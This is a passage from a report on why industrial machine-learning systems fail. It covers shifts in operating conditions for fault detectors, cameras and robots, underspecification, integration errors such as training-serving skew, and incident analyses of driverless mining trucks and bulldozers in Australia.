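Sudarshan and Seider generate the missing events in a simulator. Their method, forward-flux sampling, divides the path from normal operation to an accident into stages, for example by reactor temperature. The simulator adds random disturbances and runs many times from the first stage. Whenever a run reaches the next stage, the program saves that state and starts new runs from it. If one run in ten advances at each of four stages, the probability of an accident is 1 in 10,000. A few hundred short runs can estimate this probability, whereas ordinary simulation would need about 10,000 runs to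 produce one accident.

Sudarshan and Seider then fit models that predict, from the temperature and concentrations, how likely the reactor is to continue into the dangerous state. Alarms sound when that probability gets too high. They compare the models by the number and efficiency of these alarms as well as by average error. This is sensible because a model with a small average error could still raise the alarm too late. But the simulated accidents are only as realistic as the simulator, so a runaway reaction that begins with a mislabelled drum of chemicals will not appear unless someone has programmed it.

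### Bearings and motors in new conditions

Many published tests of fault detection do not check whether a model still works after a part is replaced, the change that matters most in maintenance. Researchers record the vibration of a few bearings, cut the recordings into pieces, and put pieces from the same bearing into both the training and the test data. The model can then score well by recognising the bearing instead of the fault. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, and nine split it by operating condition, such as load, which still left the same bearings in both sets. The last did not explain its split. All 18 reported results above 94%, and several reported 100%.

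When earlier researchers kept the test bearings out of the training data, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60%. Training on fewer bearings could have caused some of that drop. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test bearings. They attribute the difference in accuracy to overlap between the training and test data.

Their own tests on bearings the models had not been trained on gave mixed results. On one public dataset, the best model averaged an AUROC of 93%. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of faults, it gave false alarms in about 7% of cases without inner-ring damage, but in 46% of cases without damage to the cage that holds the balls. On another dataset, the best average AUROC was just under 80%. Training on more bearings helped, even when the total amount of training stayed about the same.

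In *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions*, Wheat, Habibi and colleagues (2025) ran a motor on a test bench with three healthy and three damaged bearings. Each test of a simple classifier used a bearing missing from its training data, at a speed at least 1,000 revolutions a minute and a load at least 5 newton-metres away from any in training. The classifier was right 58% of the time with standard frequency analysis. With envelope analysis, another common technique, it was right 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

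Much of this shift is predictable, because the frequencies of a bearing's vibration rise with shaft speed. Wheat and colleagues rescaled each recording so that each multiple of shaft speed always fell in the same place. They then used healthy recordings to estimate how vibration energy depends on speed and load, and subtracted that effect. Accuracy rose to 94%, or 17 of the 18 combinations of bearing and speed. The correction requires steady running and a speed and load within the range covered in training. Six bearings of the same design are too few to show how well it would work in a factory.

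### Inspection cameras under different lighting

Baitieva and colleagues tested eight defect detectors on images of twelve kinds of product, before and after altering the images with noise, blur, shadows and changes of colour or perspective. They also used photographs of aircraft-engine blades taken with different lighting, backgrounds or camera angles.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, studied the detection of missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They left some test images unchanged, darkened others by up to 60%, and shrank the rest by up to 15%, as if the camera had moved back. Neither change altered which parts were present.

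| Detector | Change | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (Baitieva and colleagues) | Simulated | 91.6% | 74.4% |
| RD4AD (Baitieva and colleagues) | Simulated | 90.7% | 48.6% |
| PatchCore (Baitieva and colleagues) | Real | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| GLASS (Baitieva and colleagues) | Real | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| CSAD (Efe and Temizel) | Simulated | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD (Efe and Temizel) | Simulated | 96.4% | 62.3% |
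| Efe and Temizel's own classifier | Simulated | 93.2% | 92.5% |

Of the detectors that Efe and Temizel tested, CSAD and SALAD performed best on the original images and lost the most performance on the altered ones. Both score an image partly by its distance from images of good products, which is probably why a darker picture of a good product can get a faulty score. With a fixed cut-off, the detector would at first reject good products. But staff who face hundreds of false rejections may raise the cut-off, and the detector would then miss real defects.

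The two detectors need different remedies. SALAD still ranked faulty products above good ones fairly well when all the images had the same brightness and size, so a separate cut-off for each condition would recover most of its loss. CSAD ranked them poorly even then, which no change of cut-off can correct, so the plant would have to keep the lighting and camera as they were during training. Efe and Temizel's classifier lost very little through either its ranking or its cut-off. They suggest this may be because it learned from good images and the same images with artificial defects added, so that a change in lighting affects both alike, but their tests do not establish the reason. They did not test the classifier under real changes of lighting and do not claim it would withstand them.

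Real changes in conditions often reduce a detector's performance less than simulated ones. The eight detectors lost 1.6 to 17.1 points on the engine blades and 17.2 to 42.1 on the altered images, although the products also differed. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tests two versions of a recent detector on MVTec AD 2, which contains images of products photographed under several kinds of lighting. Overexposure slightly improved the AUROC, and the largest loss was 6.7 points. The losses also differed between the two versions. Under one kind of lighting, the version that was better at recognising faulty images lost 9.3 points on a measure of how well it located the defect.

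Comparisons between datasets can exaggerate the effect of a change in conditions. PatchCore's score for locating defects falls from 92.7% on an older benchmark to 53.8% on MVTec AD 2, but *SPARC* (2026) notes that the newer set also has different products and harder defects. Tests within a single dataset still show substantial losses from new lighting and viewpoints. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports losses of 1.7 to 16 points when only the background changes.

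### Robots with a displaced camera

Recent robot controllers handle changes in lighting much better than many defect detectors. In *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, the controllers succeeded 90–100% of the time under new shadows, new colour temperatures and a 500-fold change in brightness. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) also finds that brightness has little effect, and suggests that training on artificially varied images explains this.

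Changing a camera's direction can reduce a robot's success rate more than changing the lighting. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares a robot's performance on 80 simulated household tasks under normal and changed conditions. The robot completed 59 tasks under normal conditions, 57 under the strongest lighting change, and only 44 after a medium change in the camera's direction. Under the new lighting, it failed ten tasks it had completed normally and completed eight it had failed, so the totals understate how much its results changed.

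In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), moving the cameras lowered the performance of π0.5, a widely used robot model, by 16.0 points, while a model designed for movable cameras lost 0.8. On physical robots, the new model's lead over π0.5 grew from 11.7 points at familiar camera positions to 45.0 at unfamiliar ones. Losing a view can be worse. Covering the robot's wrist camera reduced π0.5's success rate to 2% in MolmoSpaces. A warehouse picking robot could lose that view to dust or a loose piece of film.

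The newest models may be more tolerant of changed conditions. *EffectWAM* (2026) reports at least 88.66% success for its own model under each of seven kinds of change, including camera position. The tests mostly involve laboratory and household tasks, and they measure how often the robot finishes, not what it hits when it fails.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Sometimes the training data do not determine which relation the model learns. Suppose two thermometers in a tank always agreed while the plant was recording data, and a model estimates the temperature as

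f = a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the two readings. Every value of a fits the records equally well, so training settles on one that depends on its random starting point. If the second thermometer later reads ten degrees high, a model with a = 1 is still correct, while a model with a = 0 is wrong by ten degrees. No test on the old records could have distinguished them.

Models that perform almost equally well on ordinary test data can perform very differently under other conditions, a problem called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it in full-sized models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and other chance choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the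 classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A better score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict a better score on the pixelated ones. The effect was much weaker when only the brightness changed.

The same researchers trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable confidence estimates for the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type. A factory that replaces its inspection camera could have the same problem, and its original acceptance test would not reveal it.

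Later studies suggest that choosing the best of several training runs is not a reliable solution. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how many images a model provably classifies the same way after any sufficiently small alteration. For models that recognise handwritten digits, the training runs that did best on one test set also did best on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6%, but for models that recognise frost in images of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical researchers need stronger evidence before calling one model better than another, because two runs of the same model can differ significantly.

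These experiments affect how to read the industrial results, even though they did not use industrial models. *Reproducing INP-Former*, for example, reports its lighting results for a single seed, so another training run might lose more or less performance. A plant can reduce this uncertainty by training several copies of a model and testing each under the changes it expects, such as a dimmer lamp or a replacement sensor.

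### Can a plant detect unfamiliar conditions?

The simplest way to detect a change in conditions is to monitor statistics of the inputs, such as the average brightness of each hour's images. This takes little computation and would detect a failing lamp. But with enough data, even a trivial change triggers an alarm. The average brightness of 10,000 images varies by chance only a hundredth as much as the brightness of a single image. A shift of 3% of the normal spread between images is therefore three times the chance variation in the average, which is enough to set off many alarms, although it may have no effect on the model.

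Wheat and colleagues measured the size of the shift instead. They pooled recordings from the training and new conditions and tested whether a classifier could tell them apart. If it fails, the conditions are similar. The one combination of bearing and speed that their fault detector got wrong was also the easiest for the classifier to distinguish from the training conditions, with a classification error of 6%, compared with at least 35% for all the others. This is encouraging, but it is only one failure. They also compared healthy bearings only with healthy ones and damaged bearings only with damaged ones, which requires already knowing what the detector is meant to find out.

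Other methods test each input separately, often by measuring its distance from the training data. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that most defect detectors could double as drift detectors, because their scores change so readily. That sensitivity is also a drawback, because either a cracked part or a dim lamp could cause a high score. Photographing a part of known quality every hour would help distinguish the two causes.

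False alarms are a serious problem for any test applied to every part. Suppose that 200 parts in a million are unfamiliar, and that a test catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the familiar ones. It will raise about 10,200 flags, of which only 180 are correct. Staff who check more than 50 false flags for each real one are likely to stop checking carefully.

A model's confidence is a weak safeguard because it can rise in conditions the model was not trained for. Many classifiers turn a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). If a vibration classifier multiplies the signal's strength by a fixed number to get s, doubling the vibration can raise s from 3 to 6 and the stated probability of a fault from 95% to 99.8%, even though the motor may only be carrying a heavier load than any in the training data.

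Comparing several models is a better way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the models tend to disagree about them. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger type of classifier on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Pairs of models disagreed on 25.3% of these photographs, compared with 9.4% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. But the models were right on only 52.0% of the unusual photographs and agreed on 74.7%, so on average a pair must have given the same wrong answer on at least 22.7%. An alarm based on disagreement between two models would therefore have missed nearly half of each model's errors.

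None of these methods reliably detects a change in the relation between input and outcome if the inputs still look normal. The low argon reading at Nanjing, for example, was an ordinary value. Detecting such a change requires an independent measurement or a check on outcomes, such as cutting open a sample of castings each week. For a model that predicts gearbox failures, the outcomes may not be known for years.

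## How do errors of implementation and integration cause accidents?

A machine-learning system can fail even if its model was trained well and nothing in the plant has changed, because the software around the model can supply it with the wrong numbers or mishandle its output. An error of implementation is a mistake within one piece of that software, such as a formula with the wrong units. An error of integration occurs when pieces that each work as their builders intended rest on different assumptions.

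### Inputs prepared in two ways

Engineers usually train a model on archived data and then run it on live signals. Separate programs often prepare the two sets of data, so the values the model receives in operation can differ from those it was trained on. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes this mismatch, known as training-serving skew, as the main correctness concern in research on such systems.

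In an invented example, engineers train a controller's model on absolute pressure, which is measured from a vacuum. The live transmitter reports gauge pressure, which is measured relative to the surrounding air and is about 1 bar lower. When a vessel is at 7 bar absolute, the model receives 6 and raises the pressure until the transmitter shows 7, when the true pressure is 8 bar absolute. The outcome resembles the one at Nanjing, but this instrument is accurate, so recalibrating it would not reveal the fault. A small error in units can be more dangerous than a large one because it is harder to detect. If the transmitter had reported in kilopascals instead, it would have sent 600, and a simple range check would have rejected the value.

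Most programs also rescale each input before it reaches the model, often with

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the reading, and μ and σ are the average and the spread of the training data. Suppose μ is 150 °C and σ is 5 °C, so a reactor at 160 °C gives z = 2. If a technician updates μ to 155 °C from recent data but leaves the model alone, 160 °C gives z = 1, which used to mean 155 °C. The model now responds to a hot reactor as if it were five degrees cooler.

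Images need more preparation, so more can go wrong. *ML-EXray* (2021) tests image classifiers with one faulty preparation step at a time, such as the wrong resizing method, colour order, brightness scale or orientation. If a program swaps red and blue, for example, the model receives an image in which a rusty casting looks blue, although the camera's display looks normal.

Two correct programs can also produce different results from the same input. According to *SysNoise* (2023), common image libraries turn the same file into slightly different pixel values, partly because some use a faster, less exact calculation. A model loses accuracy if engineers train it with one library and run it with another. In *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the step that crops each image to its centre changed the accuracy of well-known models by 1.45% to 7.5%. These are general tests of image software, so they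 don't measure how much accuracy a factory inspection camera would lose.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends using the same code to prepare inputs for training and for live use, which removes differences between the two instead of relying on tests to find them. Some cloud services also warn developers when an expected input is missing or an unexpected one appears, but *MLmisFinder* (2026) lists ignoring these mismatches as one way developers misuse such services. Neither measure would catch the pressure error, because the input has the right name and a plausible value, and the shared code would process it correctly.

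### Late and mistimed data

Inputs can be out of date even when the code that prepares them is correct. If a quantity changes at a steady rate, the error is the rate of change multiplied by the age of the reading. When a reactor is heating up by 2 degrees a minute, a temperature reading that arrives five minutes late will be 10 degrees too low. A three-second-old position for a truck travelling at 40 km/h will be off by about 33 metres. Because these readings were correct when the instruments took them, only a reliable time stamp would show that they are now wrong.

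A wrong time stamp can also spoil the training data. Suppose a laboratory takes a sample at 10:00 and enters the result at noon, but the archive files the result under 10:00. A model trained on the archive learns to use a result that won't be available until two hours later in live operation. It will do well in tests on the archive but worse in the plant. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the inputs in each training example to values that had arrived by the time of the prediction.

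Delayed data contributed to a collision at a Western Australian mine in October 2018 (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, 2024). A driverless truck had stopped on a ramp, and a worker restarted it and drove it manually into the path of another driverless truck. The restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position. The driver had no warning of this delay and could not see the other truck coming from behind. A learned driving system that relied on the same broadcasts would have had the same gap in its data.

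### Changes that spread

Technical debt, a term Ward Cunningham coined in 1992, is the extra work that a hasty software design causes later. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the term to machine learning, arguing that these systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and others of their own (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, 2026). According to the summary of their work in *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020), the code that trains and runs a model is only a small part of the system. The rest collects and checks data, manages settings and monitors the results. Because of hidden dependencies between these parts, a small change in one can affect others unnoticed, which the Google researchers called "Changing Anything Changes Everything" (cited in *Technology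 Ethics in Action*, 2022).

Even improving one model can cause damage if another model depends on its errors. In a cement kiln, for example, one model might estimate the temperature from a camera image and read ten degrees too high, while a second model controls the fuel. The second model was trained on data from good past operation, when the kiln was at 1,450 °C and the estimate was 1,460 °C, so it adjusts the fuel to keep the estimate at 1,460 °C. If engineers then correct only the first model, the second will heat the kiln to 1,460 °C, which is ten degrees too hot.

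A common precaution is a shadow deployment, an advisory trial of the new version on live data. A shadow test of the camera model alone would have shown only that the new version was more accurate, so the engineers would have had to test both models together. *Reshaping the SDLC* notes that undoing a change may likewise mean restoring the earlier data preparation as well as the earlier model. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that mines with driverless trucks put considerable effort into testing software updates, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed.

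Tukur and colleagues reviewed 60 studies, identified 31 types of technical debt in AI systems and linked them to six safety hazards. Their review shows how widely engineers recognise technical debt as a problem, but not how often it causes accidents.

*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 121 faults in how parts of a robot system interact. The faults came from ten open-source projects built on ROS, a framework in which separate programs exchange messages under agreed names. If a developer mistypes a name, a program can wait for data that never arrives. Badly arranged connections between programs accounted for 19% of the faults. In one case, a cancel request from the user interface crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle.

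Chen and colleagues sampled faults that developers had reported, explained and fixed, so the proportions may differ for faults that nobody has found. The projects mainly handle navigation, arm movement and hardware, but a learned model would exchange messages with the rest of the robot in the same way. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) covers 885 faults in robots that do use AI. These faults had 18 underlying causes and affected 13 kinds of component.

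### Two maps of the same mine

No official investigation seems to have traced an industrial accident to the data supplied to a learned model. The closest well-documented cases involve self-driving machines in Australian mines. Investigators describe digital maps, position signals, operating modes and stopping rules, but do not establish a fault in a learned component in any case. The accidents are still relevant because a learned component would have to work with the same maps, signals and modes.

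In August 2014, driverless trucks were hauling waste at night in an open pit in Western Australia. The control room operator directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to reach an excavator. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground, according to *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, a report by the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck's route, and tried but failed to avoid a collision. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

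The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond and stop in time. The cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA also blamed the mine's process for planning and assigning roads. In effect, someone had released a road in the software without adding it to the layout on the ground.

A learned driving model that took its routes from the same control system would have made the same turn. However, a model that predicted the movements of other vehicles could have slowed the truck before the water cart entered its path, if its training had included drivers who did not expect a truck to turn.

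In May 2018, after an incorrect update to its digital boundary, a driverless drill crossed the cones marking the correct boundary and entered an area where people were working. Workers noticed and called the control room, which stopped the drill about 15 metres from a manned drill, according to the incident summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote. A learned vision system could have recognised the cones, but that would have helped only if the system could overrule the digital boundary.

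### Two trucks that resumed their last command

In December 2019, two driverless trucks in Western Australia drove forward as operators were about to board them. *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (DMIRS, 2021), from the state's mines department, describes the events that led to this. A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed, and some nearby vehicles lost contact with the network. The control system surrounded these vehicles with a safety bubble, an area that driverless trucks must not enter. This put the two trucks into exception mode, which held them in place without cancelling their last command.

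| Event | State of the two trucks | What staff believed |
|---|---|---|
| The trailer fails and nearby vehicles lose contact | They stop and enter exception mode | The trucks have lost contact too |
| Two operators go to move the trucks by hand | Exception mode, held by the safety bubble | The trucks cannot resume by themselves |
| Staff deactivate the vehicles that lost contact | Exception mode until staff deactivate the last one | No driverless truck in the area can resume |
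| The safety bubble disappears | Autonomous mode, with the last command resumed | The operators learn otherwise when the horns sound |

One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks needed a command and a clear path to move. They had the command throughout, so they started when the path was cleared. A separate mode, "suspended", would have made them safe to approach. DMIRS also found that the operators had not looked at the lights showing each truck's mode, and that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls.

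Burgess-Limerick and colleagues write that control was lost "despite all systems functioning as designed". That is a fair description of the trucks, but the wireless trailer had failed, and DMIRS lists the network's limited redundancy as a contributory cause. The regulator's first summary stated, as the staff had believed, that the trucks had lost communication. Anyone relying on that summary would have looked for a fault in the trucks' communications instead of in the rule that restarted them.

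A learned driving program would not have prevented this near miss, because the mode rules would still have made the truck resume. DMIRS also notes that the trucks did not detect a person about to board. A learned person detector might have corrected that, if it could detect someone close to the wheels or on the ladder and keep the truck stationary.

A similar restart caused a collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, as Australia's Mining Monthly reports in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*. After communications failed, an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back, and a driverless truck resumed reversing and hit the excavator. Nobody was injured, and the state's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects.

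### A wet road at Jimblebar

On 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. The state's director of mine safety said that an unloaded truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one (AMSJ, *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*). The unloaded truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. No workers were nearby.

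BHP told the regulator that it had not restricted the trucks' speed because the weather had changed so suddenly. According to Mining Technology, the state's code of practice had only a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather. The regulator ordered BHP to put adequate controls in place while it investigated. It does not seem to have published a final report, so what is known about the causes comes largely from the company.

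The effect of rain on braking is easy to estimate. On a level road, once the brakes are fully on, a truck needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

to stop, where v is its speed, μ the grip between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a grip of 0.6, a truck at 27 km/h stops in about 5 metres. If rain cuts the grip to 0.2, it needs about 14 metres, and to stop in the original distance it would have to slow to about 16 km/h. These grip values are illustrative, but they show why a speed limit that is safe on a dry road can be unsafe minutes later.

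Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found ten incidents involving lost traction among 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents from 2010 to 2021. In a 2017 case, a truck was going down a ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slide, probably because someone had put too much water on the road. The truck braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h. It then left its programmed path, which triggered hard braking, and slid into a bank of earth. Engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed, but the researchers question the design because emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide.

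At Jimblebar, a learned controller would also have driven too fast if it had depended on someone in the control room to lower the speed limit. A controller that estimated grip from wheel slip might have slowed down sooner. A controller could also learn to steer out of a slide, though mines have few recordings of slides to train it on. But if the truck kept a fixed rule to brake hard whenever it left its path, that rule would override the learned response during the slide.

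### The excavator missing from the data at Wilpinjong

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into an excavator with an operator on board at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The best account is the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019). A remote operator was supervising three bulldozers as they pushed earth along parallel slots. The remote operator controlled the first push in each slot, and the bulldozer then repeated the task by itself, using satellite positioning. The excavator was clearing loose material from the rock face behind the slots.

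Two digital fences surrounded the area. The outer one raised an alarm when a suitably equipped vehicle crossed it, and the inner one stopped any bulldozer from leaving. The excavator was already inside both, so neither could keep it away from the bulldozers. The control system also lacked the excavator's position, because the excavator did not have the bulldozers' positioning equipment and a damaged sensor had disabled the other system on board.

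That left a bank of earth, radio contact and the excavator operator's view to keep the machines apart. The bank ended beside slot 16, where one bulldozer was still working. The excavator operator thought all the bulldozers had moved to the southern end, and piled-up earth blocked the view. The remote operator was dealing with a fault on another machine. As the excavator passed the end of the bank, the bulldozer hit it at about 7 km/h and pushed it 1.5 metres sideways.

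A semi-autonomous bulldozer kept driving toward its programmed position and hit an excavator several times. It stopped only after its tracks slipped for five seconds, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator tried to radio the remote operator but could not get through and had no other way to stop the bulldozer, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's preliminary account, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019). The excavator operator was not injured.

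Earlier changes had made the arrangement more dangerous. The mine had gone from one semi-autonomous bulldozer in 2015 to four in 2018, but had not considered in its risk assessment whether the extra machines required extra protection. It had also switched to a smaller excavator, whose cab was at about the same height as the heavy ripper box on the back of a bulldozer. The assessment listed collision avoidance as a possible measure for manned machines, but the mine decided that this was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, the mine installed a system on the excavator that stops any bulldozer within 20 metres of it. Workers in the area now carry a device that can stop every bulldozer within 400 metres.

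A learned program for planning the pushes would have sent the bulldozer into the excavator too, because the excavator's position was not in its data. The bulldozer's rear-facing camera sent a picture to the remote operator's screen. A learned detector might have recognised the excavator in that picture and prevented the collision, if it had been able to stop the bulldozer. If the detector had missed the excavator, the bulldozer would have kept pushing until its tracks slipped, unless engineers had also given it a way to detect contact.

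## What part do human operators play?

Automation changes what people do around a machine but rarely removes them. They supervise it, take over from it, maintain it and work beside it, and each role has its own risks. A person was supervising the bulldozer that hit the excavator at Wilpinjong, and in 2019 two driverless trucks moved off unexpectedly as operators were boarding them.

A supervisor watches several machines and steps in when one needs help. A mine controller interviewed for Pascoe's thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020) said one person looked after 25 trucks on average. If that person looked at each truck in turn for five seconds, a truck travelling at 40 km/h would cover about 1.3 km between looks.

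Operators take over a machine when it cannot finish a task by itself, controlling it directly from its cab or remotely. Maintenance brings people within reach of moving parts. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) describes a technician who put a hand into a spinning lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) because it looked stationary.

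Workers drive water carts, graders and light vehicles on the same roads as driverless trucks. In 18 of the 53 driverless-truck incidents in the Western Australian summaries, a manned vehicle entered a truck's assigned path, and seven of the 18 ended in a collision, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*.

Automation also creates new tasks. Pascoe (2023) lists building virtual models of the mine, clearing objects that have stopped a truck, and calling trucks into the loading area. A mistake in any of these can send a truck to the wrong place.

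### A study of 998 truck incidents

Pascoe and colleagues compared manned and driverless haul trucks at one Western Australian iron ore mine from July 2013 to June 2018. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as BHP's Jimblebar mine. During this time, the mine replaced its manned trucks with driverless ones. A researcher read 1,223 reports from the company's safety database, found 998 that involved a haul truck, and classified each of these by type of control, type of incident and hazard.

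The trucks drove themselves, but Pascoe and colleagues do not say that any of the trucks' functions were learned. The trucks probably had no neural network for telling objects apart, because they could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, and Open Autonomy, a trade site, states that a haul truck needs neural networks to distinguish boulders, people and equipment. The study is therefore evidence about automation in general.

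The published rates imply about 585,000 hours of manned driving and 499,000 hours of driverless operation. The other rates in the table are based on those hours.

| | Manned trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| Incidents per million hours, without these injuries | 735 | 860 |
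| Incidents linked to road conditions | 32 | 116 |
| Road-condition incidents per million hours | 55 | 233 |

The driverless trucks had about 11% fewer incidents per hour than trucks with drivers, entirely because there were fewer injuries. Many drivers had hurt their backs, necks or shoulders on rough roads or when an excavator dropped a heavy load into the truck, and these injuries stopped when nobody was in the cab. Other kinds of incident were more frequent with driverless trucks.

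Driverless trucks were not necessarily more dangerous in other ways, because the comparison depends heavily on what staff chose to record. The driverless trucks' incidents include 135 in which the system detected a possible collision with another machine. A driver who slowed down for a grader would probably not have reported it. Without those 135 incidents, the driverless rate excluding injuries falls from 860 to about 590 per million hours, below the rate for manned trucks.

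The way staff file incident reports also affects how safe the trucks appear. The researcher first searched for health and safety incidents but could not find some driverless-truck incidents he knew about. Staff had recorded many of them as having a financial impact rather than a safety impact, presumably because nobody was in the truck. A safety manager who searched only the safety category would have overestimated how much the new trucks had improved safety.

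### What obstacle detection did better and worse than drivers

The driverless trucks were better than human drivers at keeping track of vehicles that broadcast their positions. The system could predict that such a vehicle was heading for a truck's route and slow the truck early, though it gained this feature only after the water-cart collision of 2014. Human drivers could miss a vehicle because they were distracted or had not heard a radio call. Poor driver awareness was the most common hazard with manned trucks, at 140 incidents.

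Driverless haul trucks never failed to give way to each other, whereas manned trucks had 74 breaches of the priority rules. This was because the control system gave each driverless truck exclusive permission to use a section of road, not because of obstacle detection.

The sensors were worse at identifying what they had detected. A truck would brake as hard for a tumbleweed as for a vehicle, and some trucks slid out of their lanes when they braked. Drivers could see that a road was wet, slow down and warn each other by radio. The driverless trucks could not detect water, so they relied on traction control and on staff to set a lower speed limit. They had about four times as many incidents linked to road conditions per hour as manned trucks.

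Detection also depended on people, who had to decide whether a truck could continue after an object stopped it. In some cases a truck correctly detected a bank of earth that surveyors had not added to the virtual mine. The path could look clear on the technicians' screen, so they overrode the truck, and it reversed over the bank. A sensor that could identify what it had detected, or a camera view of the same spot, might have prevented this.

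### Why did incidents at Jimblebar fall by more than 90%?

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, citing the same study, report that the overall rate of haul-truck incidents at Jimblebar fell by more than 90% over the years when the mine introduced driverless trucks.

| Financial year ending in June | Incidents per million hours |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 589 |
| 2015 | 858 |
| 2016 | 724 |
| 2017 | 540 |
| 2018 | 51 |

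Nearly all of the fall came in the last year. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that the mine began using only autonomous vehicles during that year, in November 2017. The timing suggests that automation helped.

But replacing drivers cannot explain a fall of this size. If driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours and manned trucks 968, replacing every manned truck would have cut the rate by about 11%. The rest must have come from improvements in the driverless trucks, changes elsewhere in the mine, or changes in what staff reported.

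The mine expanded and its trucks ran for more hours. The system became able to predict other vehicles' paths. In the early stages, trucks braked suddenly from 60 to 20 km/h on reaching a slow zone. Staff learned where to set speed limits in wet weather and when to clear an obstacle. The study does not separate the effects of these changes, and it has no comparison mine that kept its drivers.

The figures are also inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues give an overall rate of 921 incidents per million hours, but the highest annual rate is 858, and an average cannot exceed the highest figure in it. The annual and overall rates must use different counts of hours or incidents, so it is uncertain whether the rate actually fell by 90%.

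Later company figures reported by Haight and Burgess-Limerick also favour driverless trucks. BHP claims that Jimblebar, which uses autonomous trucks, has 75% fewer collisions than its mines without them. Rio Tinto reports about 0.27 near-miss collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. Most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, so its autonomous and manned sites may differ in roads, training and reporting. BHP was also running a separate programme to prevent collisions between mobile machines. Driverless trucks probably do reduce collisions, but these comparisons cannot show by how much.

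### Over-reliance, lost skill and surprise

Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its performance justifies. It can develop even in a careful person. Suppose a controller makes one bad decision in every 1,000, and an operator checks 20 decisions per shift. On average, the operator will find one mistake every 50 shifts. After weeks of finding nothing, the operator will think it reasonable to check less often, and nothing will correct that impression until a bad decision goes unnoticed.

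People who work beside the machines can also rely on them too much. In January 2018, a driverless haul truck in Western Australia was turning at an intersection when a light vehicle approached from the opposite direction. The truck braked and stopped, but the light vehicle failed to give way and passed less than 10 metres in front of it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop, since a haul truck is hard to overlook at that distance. They point out that the same behaviour could be fatal on a slippery road. Nobody seems to have asked the driver, so their explanation remains an inference.

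Loss of manual skill is a risk when people rarely operate a machine by hand but must still be able to. A plant operator who used to change the load every day may now do it only twice a year, when the automatic controller has failed and left the plant in an unusual state, so the operator is out of practice and the task is harder than usual. The evidence from mining is thin. Haight and Burgess-Limerick mention one possible case, in which a worker drove an autonomous truck a short distance by hand and parked it, and the truck rolled into a light vehicle, though a driver who parks trucks every day could have made the same mistake.

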